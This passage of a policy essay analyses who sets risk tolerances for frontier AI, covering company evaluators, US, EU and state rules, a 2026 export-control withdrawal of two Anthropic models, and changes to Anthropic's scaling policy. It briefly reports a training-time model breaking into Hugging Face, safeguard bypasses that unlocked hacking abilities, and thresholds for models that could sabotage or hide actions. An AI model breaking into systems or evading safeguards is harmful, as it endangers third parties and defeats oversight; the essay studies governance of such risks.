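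Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that bank examiners work for the government, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, that some METR employees have close social ties to AI company staff, and that METR accepts free use of the companies' models. METR acknowledges the free access, but it takes its funding from donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

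The point about authority is the strongest of these. METR's ties to the industry are a reason for caution, but it has twice published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which an evaluator beholden to the industry would probably have avoided. Anthropic's policy already bars formal external reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Applying those conditions to embedded teams and publishing the results would answer much of what Gyges says about independence. But it wouldn't give METR any power, or a right to stay if Anthropic wanted it to leave.

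### Should the company decide?

The people who build a model know the most about it. They can see failed experiments and early warning signs that never reach a public report. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's new monitoring system, as Constantin describes it, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity during training, and no outside board could meet and vote in that time.

But OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was why the company's monitoring wasn't running on that model. Inside knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, and evaluators embedded in the company can now have much of it too.

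The argument from speed is a good reason to give someone inside the company the power to stop a training run, which has to be possible at once. It doesn't support a power to approve, because a release can usually wait a few days for a board vote. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra had crossed the threshold, which would have been plenty of time for a board to meet. Waiting does delay any help the model would give people, such as finding security flaws that defenders could fix, but a board can take that into account.

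The conflict of interest is easiest to see by returning to the rule of accepting a risk when the benefit exceeds the expected harm. Suppose a company receives a share $a$ of its model's benefit $B$ and would bear a share $c$ of the harm $H$ from a catastrophe. If it considers only its own position, it accepts a probability $p$ as long as:

$$aB\ge c\,pH,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le \frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{B}{H}$$

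With $a$ at 10% and $c$ at 1%, the company accepts ten times the risk it would if it counted everyone's benefits and harms. If society as a whole would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, the company accepts 1 in 1,000. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so for a large enough catastrophe $c$ becomes very small and the ratio grows. This matters even if executives are honest. They may sincerely care about the public, which brings their choice closer to society's, but they also have to interpret words like "significantly" and "low" under pressure from competitors and investors.

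Publishing a bad decision makes it more embarrassing, but the same people still make it. Protecting employees who object helps uncover facts, and a second approver helps only if that person isn't under the same pressure. A binding vote by people who gain nothing from the release addresses the conflict most directly. Anthropic's Trust is designed to consist of such people, but the company requires its approval only when a marginal risk argument matters a great deal. The Trust also depends mostly on reports and briefings that the company prepares.

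A better arrangement would combine parts that already exist. Executives would keep the power to stop a model immediately. An independent body such as the Trust would have to approve the risk tolerance, any loosening of it and any release whose risk comes close to it. Embedded evaluators would give that body their unredacted findings before it votes, much as Transluce will with OpenAI's committee. The company could keep its trade secrets from the public, since the body's members would still see the evidence. Only an outside authority could stop the company from abolishing this arrangement by changing its own rules.

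### Who sets the limit for a training run?

No leading AI company appears to have published whether it sets numeric limits on harm within a training run, or who chooses them. In the academic experiments, the researchers chose the limit. A company's research team may do the same, and a senior executive could then approve a risk report without seeing the limit.

The closest public evidence comes from OpenAI's guidelines for training, under which senior leaders can each veto a run. They are deciding whether to train, not what rate of harmful behaviour to allow. The company has published one figure for its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% extra computing, and Constantin reports that the monitoring is now mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Someone decided that the monitoring was worth that much computing, but the figure doesn't set a limit on what the model may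 do.

Embedded evaluators could find out more. For its first assessment at OpenAI, METR is due to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to versions of the model saved during training and to records of misbehaviour. If the training program contains a limit on harm, METR should be able to ask who chose it, whether anyone changed it during the run and who had to agree. OpenAI could publish those answers without revealing how the model works.

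## What governments and the public decide

A government could decide how much risk is acceptable instead of leaving the decision to the company. Under most laws and agreements so far, developers must choose their own tolerance, write it down and keep to it. The United States went further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, but the department has not published the level of risk that made them unacceptable.

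It is easier to see who is really deciding if we ask how severe a harm each rule covers, how likely the rule allows that harm to be, what test shows that the limit is met, and who chose the severity, the limit and the test.

### Rules that leave the tolerance to the developer

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they chose the thresholds. The commitments set no numbers for severity or probability, and nobody can enforce them.

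Companies have often fallen short of the promise to explain their thresholds. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. Under those standards, an organisation should justify the criteria it uses to judge a risk, but the companies often left the reasons for their thresholds implicit.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must divide each risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin, justify its choices, and go ahead only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".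 The developer decides whether they are, and the Code doesn't set an acceptable probability.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Developers therefore have reason to care whether the Commission accepts their justifications. If it starts rejecting some of them, its decisions could gradually create a European tolerance, though not necessarily a numerical one.

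The Code may already have affected xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The framework xAI adopted in June 2026 uses the Code's vocabulary of risk tiers and safety margins, and xAI's promise to proceed only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" matches the Code word for word. xAI's two numeric limits no longer appear in these acceptance criteria. The company probably rewrote its framework to fit the Code, which calls for measurable tiers but doesn't require companies to publish a pass mark. The Commission could now ask xAI what its tiers measure.

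California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since joined Anthropic as an executive.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for computing power, revenue and harm, but it describes probability only in words. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable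 and material" risk that the developer's model will "materially contribute" to such an incident.

Suppose one developer counts a risk as material only if its yearly chance is at least 1%, and another sets the line at 1 in 100,000. The first could leave out of its assessment a risk nearly a thousand times as likely as the smallest one the second would include. A court might eventually reject the first developer's reading, but the law contains no number for the court to apply.

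The severity figures in SB 53 determine which risks a developer has to discuss, but the law doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses one of those risks. A developer could publish a framework with a very lenient tolerance, follow it exactly and comply with that part of the law. The figures are far lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework, so California's definition covers disasters that OpenAI's leaves out. But 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion and probably wouldn't count, because no single incident passes the threshold.

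New York came closer to setting a tolerance. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts have long decided which risks are reasonable, and the rule would have applied whatever a company had written in its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the ban on release.

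### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The Trump administration began 2026 with little interest in restricting AI. By May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models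 for up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. The company had released both models on June 9: Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

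The government and Anthropic describe the danger very differently. The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the problem to be a narrow bypass that uncovered a few minor software flaws. It later found in tests that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a much more serious bypass, found by Amazon and five other companies, that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

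Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent every bypass. This is persuasive if the standard was that no bypass may exist, but the government could have had a more sensible one in mind. Suppose that a narrow bypass has a 1 in 100 chance of growing into a general one, and that a general bypass would lead to $1 billion of damage with an ordinary model but $50 billion with Fable 5. The expected damage is then $10 million for the ordinary model and $500 million for Fable 5, even if the two bypasses have revealed the same flaws so far. A regulator could reasonably accept the first risk and not the second. But it would have to explain this reasoning and estimate both the probability and the damage before anyone could judge whether the withdrawal was justified.

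The government lifted the controls in stages, approving Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and ending the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That is the only clear number in the episode, and it covers only that technique, after the filter was added. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

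Anthropic acknowledges that the repair also increased over-refusal, because the new filter flags more harmless coding requests. By intervening, the government therefore changed the limits on both harmful help and refusals without publishing either. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

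Anthropic concluded that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would at least let the two sides say what they disagree about. But the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to grade. The proposal also compares a bypass with the tools already available, including other AI models, so the same bypass would score lower as those tools improve. And a government would still have to decide what score justifies a withdrawal.

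### Secret rules and a voluntary accord

The Anthropic case made it hard for other developers to treat government requests as optional. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, then widely in July after officials approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank often criticizes the president, but its reading fits the sequence of events. Fortune (2026) described the government's potential ability to turn Anthropic's models off "whenever it sees fit" as a risk to the company's planned share sale.

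According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without a new law or an existing power, and courts would probably block an attempt quickly. The Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to stop the release without setting up a permit system, so it never had to write down the conditions for a permit.

The framework required by the June order didn't fill the gap. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed a draft on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

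There is a decent argument for keeping the tests secret, since a public set of hacking exercises would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. But that doesn't justify keeping the tolerance secret, meaning the share of exercises a model may complete before it needs stronger safeguards. The government could classify every exercise and still publish that share, the reason for it, and how much damage it is trying to prevent.

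On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to have controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "police yourselves" and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

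The accord makes it somewhat harder for a company to ignore its own controls, but it doesn't set a minimum strength for them. An auditor could confirm that a filter designed to stop 90% of dangerous requests does so, and nobody would have broken the accord even if the remaining 10% led to a disaster.

| Law or agreement | Severity | Probability | Who chooses the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Severe" | "Intolerable" | Developer |
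| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | "Systemic" | "Acceptable" | Developer, with Commission oversight |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | In words | Developer |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Not published | Not published | Three federal agencies, in secret |
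| White House Accord, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Developer and its auditors |

### Proposals to give governments the final say

Some of the companies that would have to obey stricter rules are now asking for them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in June that the government should block or reverse releases that don't meet high safety standards. The Decoder notes that he took aircraft certification as his model. Two days after he wrote this, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. His objection was that the withdrawal followed no transparent legal process.

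In November, Amodei set out five principles for an AI law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but argues that the right choices can make them very small. Under the plan, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. The other principles cover evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the whole industry.

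The plan would move the decision to a public body, but an agency that inherited the phrase "unacceptable risk" would face the same problem that company executives face now, unless the law also set a probability or told the agency to set one. The speed limit is easier to put into numbers. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on improving future models, and an inspector can check a waiting period by comparing dates. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly people can find a dangerous fault. Anthropic could help answer that by publishing how long its past discoveries took.

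Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, against safety standards that governments would set. It proposes graduated limits on AI that does AI research without human direction. For other dangerous capabilities, a law would establish in advance what officials may do, starting with demands for information or more safeguards and ending with restrictions on computing power or "stronger public control". The Commerce Department had only a blunt tool in June, so adding milder measures would be a clear improvement. They might have let the department demand a repair within a few days while most customers kept using Fable 5.

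Microsoft also asks whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits altogether. No test can show that a model will never do something, so even with a tolerance of zero, someone would have to choose how many times testers must fail to elicit a capability before concluding that the model lacks it.

Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. In November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The announced aims don't include a shared limit, but a common rule on disclosure would help countries compare developers' estimates, which they will need to do before they can agree on one.

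All of these proposals need political support. Stanton expects the Democrats who take control of Congress in January to be more active on AI, but one academic told him the administration would veto whatever they pass. Companies have interests too. Mandatory tests could suit large developers that can afford them, and Anthropic would like its competitors to bear the costs it has already taken on. These interests are a reason to examine the details closely, but not to reject a public limit, which would bind Anthropic and Microsoft too.

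### How companies have consulted the public

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published scores for how well five companies set their risk tolerances. All five scored zero on whether they had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators where it was available, and zero on whether they had justified departures from the levels of risk that other industries accept.

| Company | Defining a tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators | Justifying departures from other industries |
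|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 71% | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen months earlier, in Seoul, all five companies had promised to seek outside input on their thresholds. xAI scored far higher than the others on defining a tolerance, but no higher on consulting outsiders about it. Consultation counts for only 10% of the mark for setting a tolerance (half of a component worth 20%), so a company could score 90% without consulting anyone.

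These zeros are more than a year old, and newer gradings mostly assess what the tolerances contain. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave every company a low mark for defining a tolerance. Contact with governments has increased since then. Anthropic has promised American officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research. These promises would probably earn it some credit today for seeking guidance. But the published commitments cover tests, safeguards and shared information, and neither Anthropic nor the government has announced an agreement on an acceptable probability of catastrophe. At the August meeting in Washington, the companies, which have the most to lose from a strict rule, reviewed the government's draft before the public saw it.

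Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public about matters other than violation budgets. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and found it less biased than a comparison model trained on the company's own rules, and about as capable. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this exercise.

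OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The respondents mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that international standards treat consultation as asking for feedback that people can expect to influence a decision. Both exercises fit that description, since each changed a document that shapes products. But they covered what counts as good or bad behaviour, much as labelling guidelines do. Neither covered how often a model may fail or what chance of disaster is acceptable. The companies also chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

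### What surveys can establish

Polls show that most Americans favor caution about AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 80% said yes. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so its wording may be slanted, although Gallup's result is consistent with its finding.

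Neither poll measures how much risk respondents would tolerate. "Proven safe" could mean a 1 in 100 chance of disaster to one respondent and 1 in a billion to another. A person might also support slower development without a view on how much slower. The answers are good evidence that the public wants someone other than the developers to impose limits, but very weak evidence about where those limits should be.

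People asked directly for a probability give unstable answers, as they do about other small risks. Many will pick something near the middle of whatever scale they are shown. If a survey offers choices from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the typical answer will probably be far more lenient than if it offers choices from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. A larger sample makes the answer more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

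A better survey would describe a specific event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and ask whether once in 100 years is acceptable, or once in 10,000. It would also explain what the stricter limit would require, such as waiting another year for a useful model. It would show different groups different scales and wordings. If the answers shifted tenfold with the scale, nobody should use them to set an exact limit, but they could still rule some limits out. If large majorities rejected once in 100 years under every wording, a developer that tolerated that rate could no longer plausibly claim that the public accepts it.

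A citizens' assembly involves fewer people than a poll but lets them study the question in more depth. The organisers pick perhaps a hundred people by lot and give them several weekends to question experts before they vote. This would clear up much of the confusion about small numbers, though the organisers would have to make sure that the experts didn't all come from AI companies. An assembly costs more per person than a poll, but very little compared with training a frontier model.

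### Who should choose the number

People outside the industry have a claim to decide because they bear most of the risk. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter gives most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington little say. The June directive was an extreme case because it removed foreigners' access to Fable 5, even though they would have been just as exposed to a cyberattack if the safeguards had failed.

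Individual consent can't settle how much risk from AI is acceptable. If even one person in a million refused to accept any, about 8,000 people worldwide would each have a veto. Consent has to come through institutions that can decide for everyone and that voters can replace. National legislatures are the obvious candidates, but they represent only their own citizens, which is the best argument for something like the Manchester Compact.

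It makes sense to leave the tests to specialists, because choosing which hacking exercises reveal a dangerous ability takes technical skill, and the answer may change every few months. But knowing how to build a model gives nobody special insight into how many deaths society should risk for its benefits, so the usual objection that legislators and the public don't understand the technology doesn't justify leaving that decision to specialists too. Specialists do have to explain what society would give up under a given limit, because people who pick a number without knowing that may demand something no useful model can meet, or accept far more risk than they needed to.

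A stronger objection is that governments are slow. A law can take years, and Amodei himself calls the policy apparatus "slow and rickety". Ziosi and colleagues add in their Carnegie report that acting too early can lock in rules that don't work. Both points apply mainly to rules about tests and safeguards. A limit on the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people doesn't need rewriting for each new model. Officials need a way to stop a dangerous release within hours, as the Commerce Department did, but the law could require them to publish their reasons soon afterwards and let a court review them.

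The Center for American Progress, a think tank, worries more about political abuse than about delay. It imagines an administration that gives one party early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a company's release to help a competitor. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions only with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A published limit on violations would strengthen those protections. An official who wanted to punish a company would have to show that its model exceeded the limit, and the company could point to competitors' models that exceeded it by more.

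In a workable division of labour, the legislature would set the severity and the highest acceptable probability, using surveys and assemblies to rule out limits that the public clearly rejects. An agency would choose the tests, keep the dangerous details secret, publish the pass marks and divide the allowance among developers. If a country accepted one catastrophe in 10,000 years from frontier AI and had five developers, an equal split would allow each of them one in 50,000 years. A sixth developer would reduce everyone's share. The existing five would oppose this, but without the reduction the public's risk would grow each time a new company entered the market.

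## Detecting limits that loosen under competition

Each new competitor adds to the public's risk, and may also tempt existing developers to relax their own limits. Suppose a company trains a model under a 5% limit and finds harmful responses to 8% of its test prompts. The company could retrain the model, but it could also get the same model released in any of four ways:

| What the company changes | Result for the model | Record that would reveal it |
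|---|---|---|
| The number: the limit rises from 5% to 10% | Passes at 8% | Dated copies of every version of the rule |
| The definition: insults, half of the violations, no longer count | Passes at 4% | Old and new definitions applied to the same responses |
| The test: prompts that the model always handles safely replace a random half of the old ones | Passes at 4% | Old and new tests run on the same model |
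| An exception: trusted customers get the model anyway | Fails, but the company releases it | A log of exceptions, with reasons, approvals and end dates |

Outsiders would easily notice a higher number, but could miss the other changes, because the company would still have a 5% limit.

Loosening a rule can improve it, because tests go out of date and some dangers turn out to be smaller than people feared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz points out that companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax them. Mowshowitz also argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to relax their rules than they do now, especially when a release is pending. It therefore helps to know whether a change let through a model that the old rule would have stopped.

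### Three versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic is unusually easy to check because it publishes its old policies and a dated log of changes. This also makes it easier to criticise than companies that publish less. The table compares its policy at three dates.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | Keep risk acceptable before training or deploying dangerous models | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the industry | Same | Loosened |
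| Safeguards not ready | Use interim measures, or else withdraw the model, delete it or pause training | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Same, and would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Loosened, then clarified |
| Careless competitors | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Marginal risk argument, with more disclosure and approval | Same | Wider exception, stricter procedure |
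| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | No threshold | No threshold | Loosened |
| Novel weapons | Substantial help to a modest state programme | Significant help toward harm far beyond that of COVID-19 | Replacing scarce experts, for harm like that of COVID-19 or worse | Mixed |
| Junior research work | Automating an entry-level researcher's job | A threshold for possible sabotage instead | Same, with a new name | Mixed |
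| Speed of AI progress | Two years of average progress in one | Same | Double both the expected rate and the fastest past rate, or full replacement of research staff | Speed test loosened, second route added |
| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A risk report every three to six months | Same, and must disclose redactions | Tightened |

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split this promise into a list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

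The effect is clearest for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Version 2.2 required, "at minimum", security strong enough to stop a state from stealing such a model. Since version 3.0, that level of security has been a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish its findings. A company could complete all of these worthwhile steps and still have a model that a state could steal.

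Anthropic exaggerated the contrast when it explained the change. It wrote in version 3.0 that the earlier policy had promised acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this exception central to the policy.

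The procedure for using the exception is now stricter. Anthropic must get approval from the board and the Trust when the argument plays a major role, and it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the basic split, and most of the smaller changes since February have improved oversight. The Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. But the full risk report, which used to go to all staff with regular clearance, now has to reach only 200 of them. Anthropic also clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. It could always do so, and permission to pause doesn't replace the old duty to pause.

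GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, because a promise that fails under intense competition gives false comfort until then. But the old wording also gave employees and critics something to hold the company to, and they lost it before any competitor had forced the change. Anthropic wrote in both later versions that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

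### Did the thresholds get looser?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used thresholds that the company had reworded since February. The new wording for novel weapons, which took effect on May 26, covers more weapons but fewer kinds of help. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help capable teams make weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. Now the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

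Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos 5, was below the threshold. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the kind of help described in February. Mythos 5 might still have stayed below the old threshold, because the old wording also required far greater harm. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a verdict under both wordings. The answer mattered less in practice than it would have in 2025, because the strictest safeguards at this threshold had already become recommendations.

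Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research in July. Version 3.4 of its policy excludes cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. For example, progress might have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools might have doubled it back to normal. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture accelerating progress, and a steady pace suggests that progress won't keep accelerating. The reason is coherent, but the change excludes a situation that a reader of the February policy might have expected to count.

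The speed test also has a higher baseline. Progress must now be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, as well as double the rate it would expect. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve by a factor of 9 a year, so two years of progress in one year is a factor of 81. If the fastest earlier stretch had been a factor of 12 a year, the requirement would rise to a factor of 144.

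This definition matters elsewhere in the policy, because Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only when it crosses the automated research threshold. That label triggers the mandatory external review of heavily redacted reports and two promises to delay development. Anthropic postponed all three by narrowing the definition, although it also counted a model as crossing the threshold if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

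Anthropic dropped another threshold in February. Anthropic (2026) records in its log that on February 10 the company found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 appeared two weeks later without this threshold. The replacement threshold covers models that have extensive access and could plausibly commit sabotage. A model could reach it sooner, since it requires only moderate skill at working independently and hiding actions. However, Anthropic no longer requires itself to meet the safety standard at this threshold, and says only that it expects to. Renaming the threshold from "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" only made its subject clearer.

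Earlier changes had similar timing. In 2024, after finishing one set of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety buffer, and then removed the buffer requirement. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its higher security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it began using that standard for some models the same month.

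This pattern could have an innocent explanation. People often discover the faults in a rule when they first have to apply it, so companies will tend to revise rules just before or after an important decision. Anthropic also disclosed the 2024 lapses itself and argued that rushing tests made them worse. But a company under commercial pressure would revise its rules at the same moments, so the timing of a change is a reason to examine it, though it can't show why the company made it.

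Vague terms can loosen a rule without anyone revising it. A critic argues in *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* that the company broke version 3.0's timetable by giving launch partners Mythos weeks before it published its risk discussion. Whether it did depends on whether access for selected partners counts as public deployment. Anthropic revised the rule in May, but the current text on timing still doesn't define "public deployment".

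### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
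| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed to match or exceed those competitors' safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments don't cover the case that matters most in a race, when several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it would still "strongly consider" it. A single careless company can release Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of strong safety measures, the chance that all four do is 41%. The commitment also requires Anthropic to have strong evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information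 to know which situation applies.

The commitment to use a lead for safety is better, because Anthropic would give up time when delay would harm it least. But the commitment ends when the company no longer believes its lead is significant. To check it, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic decided that it had gained or lost a significant lead, and what evidence it used. Without that information, they might not know that the commitment had ever applied.

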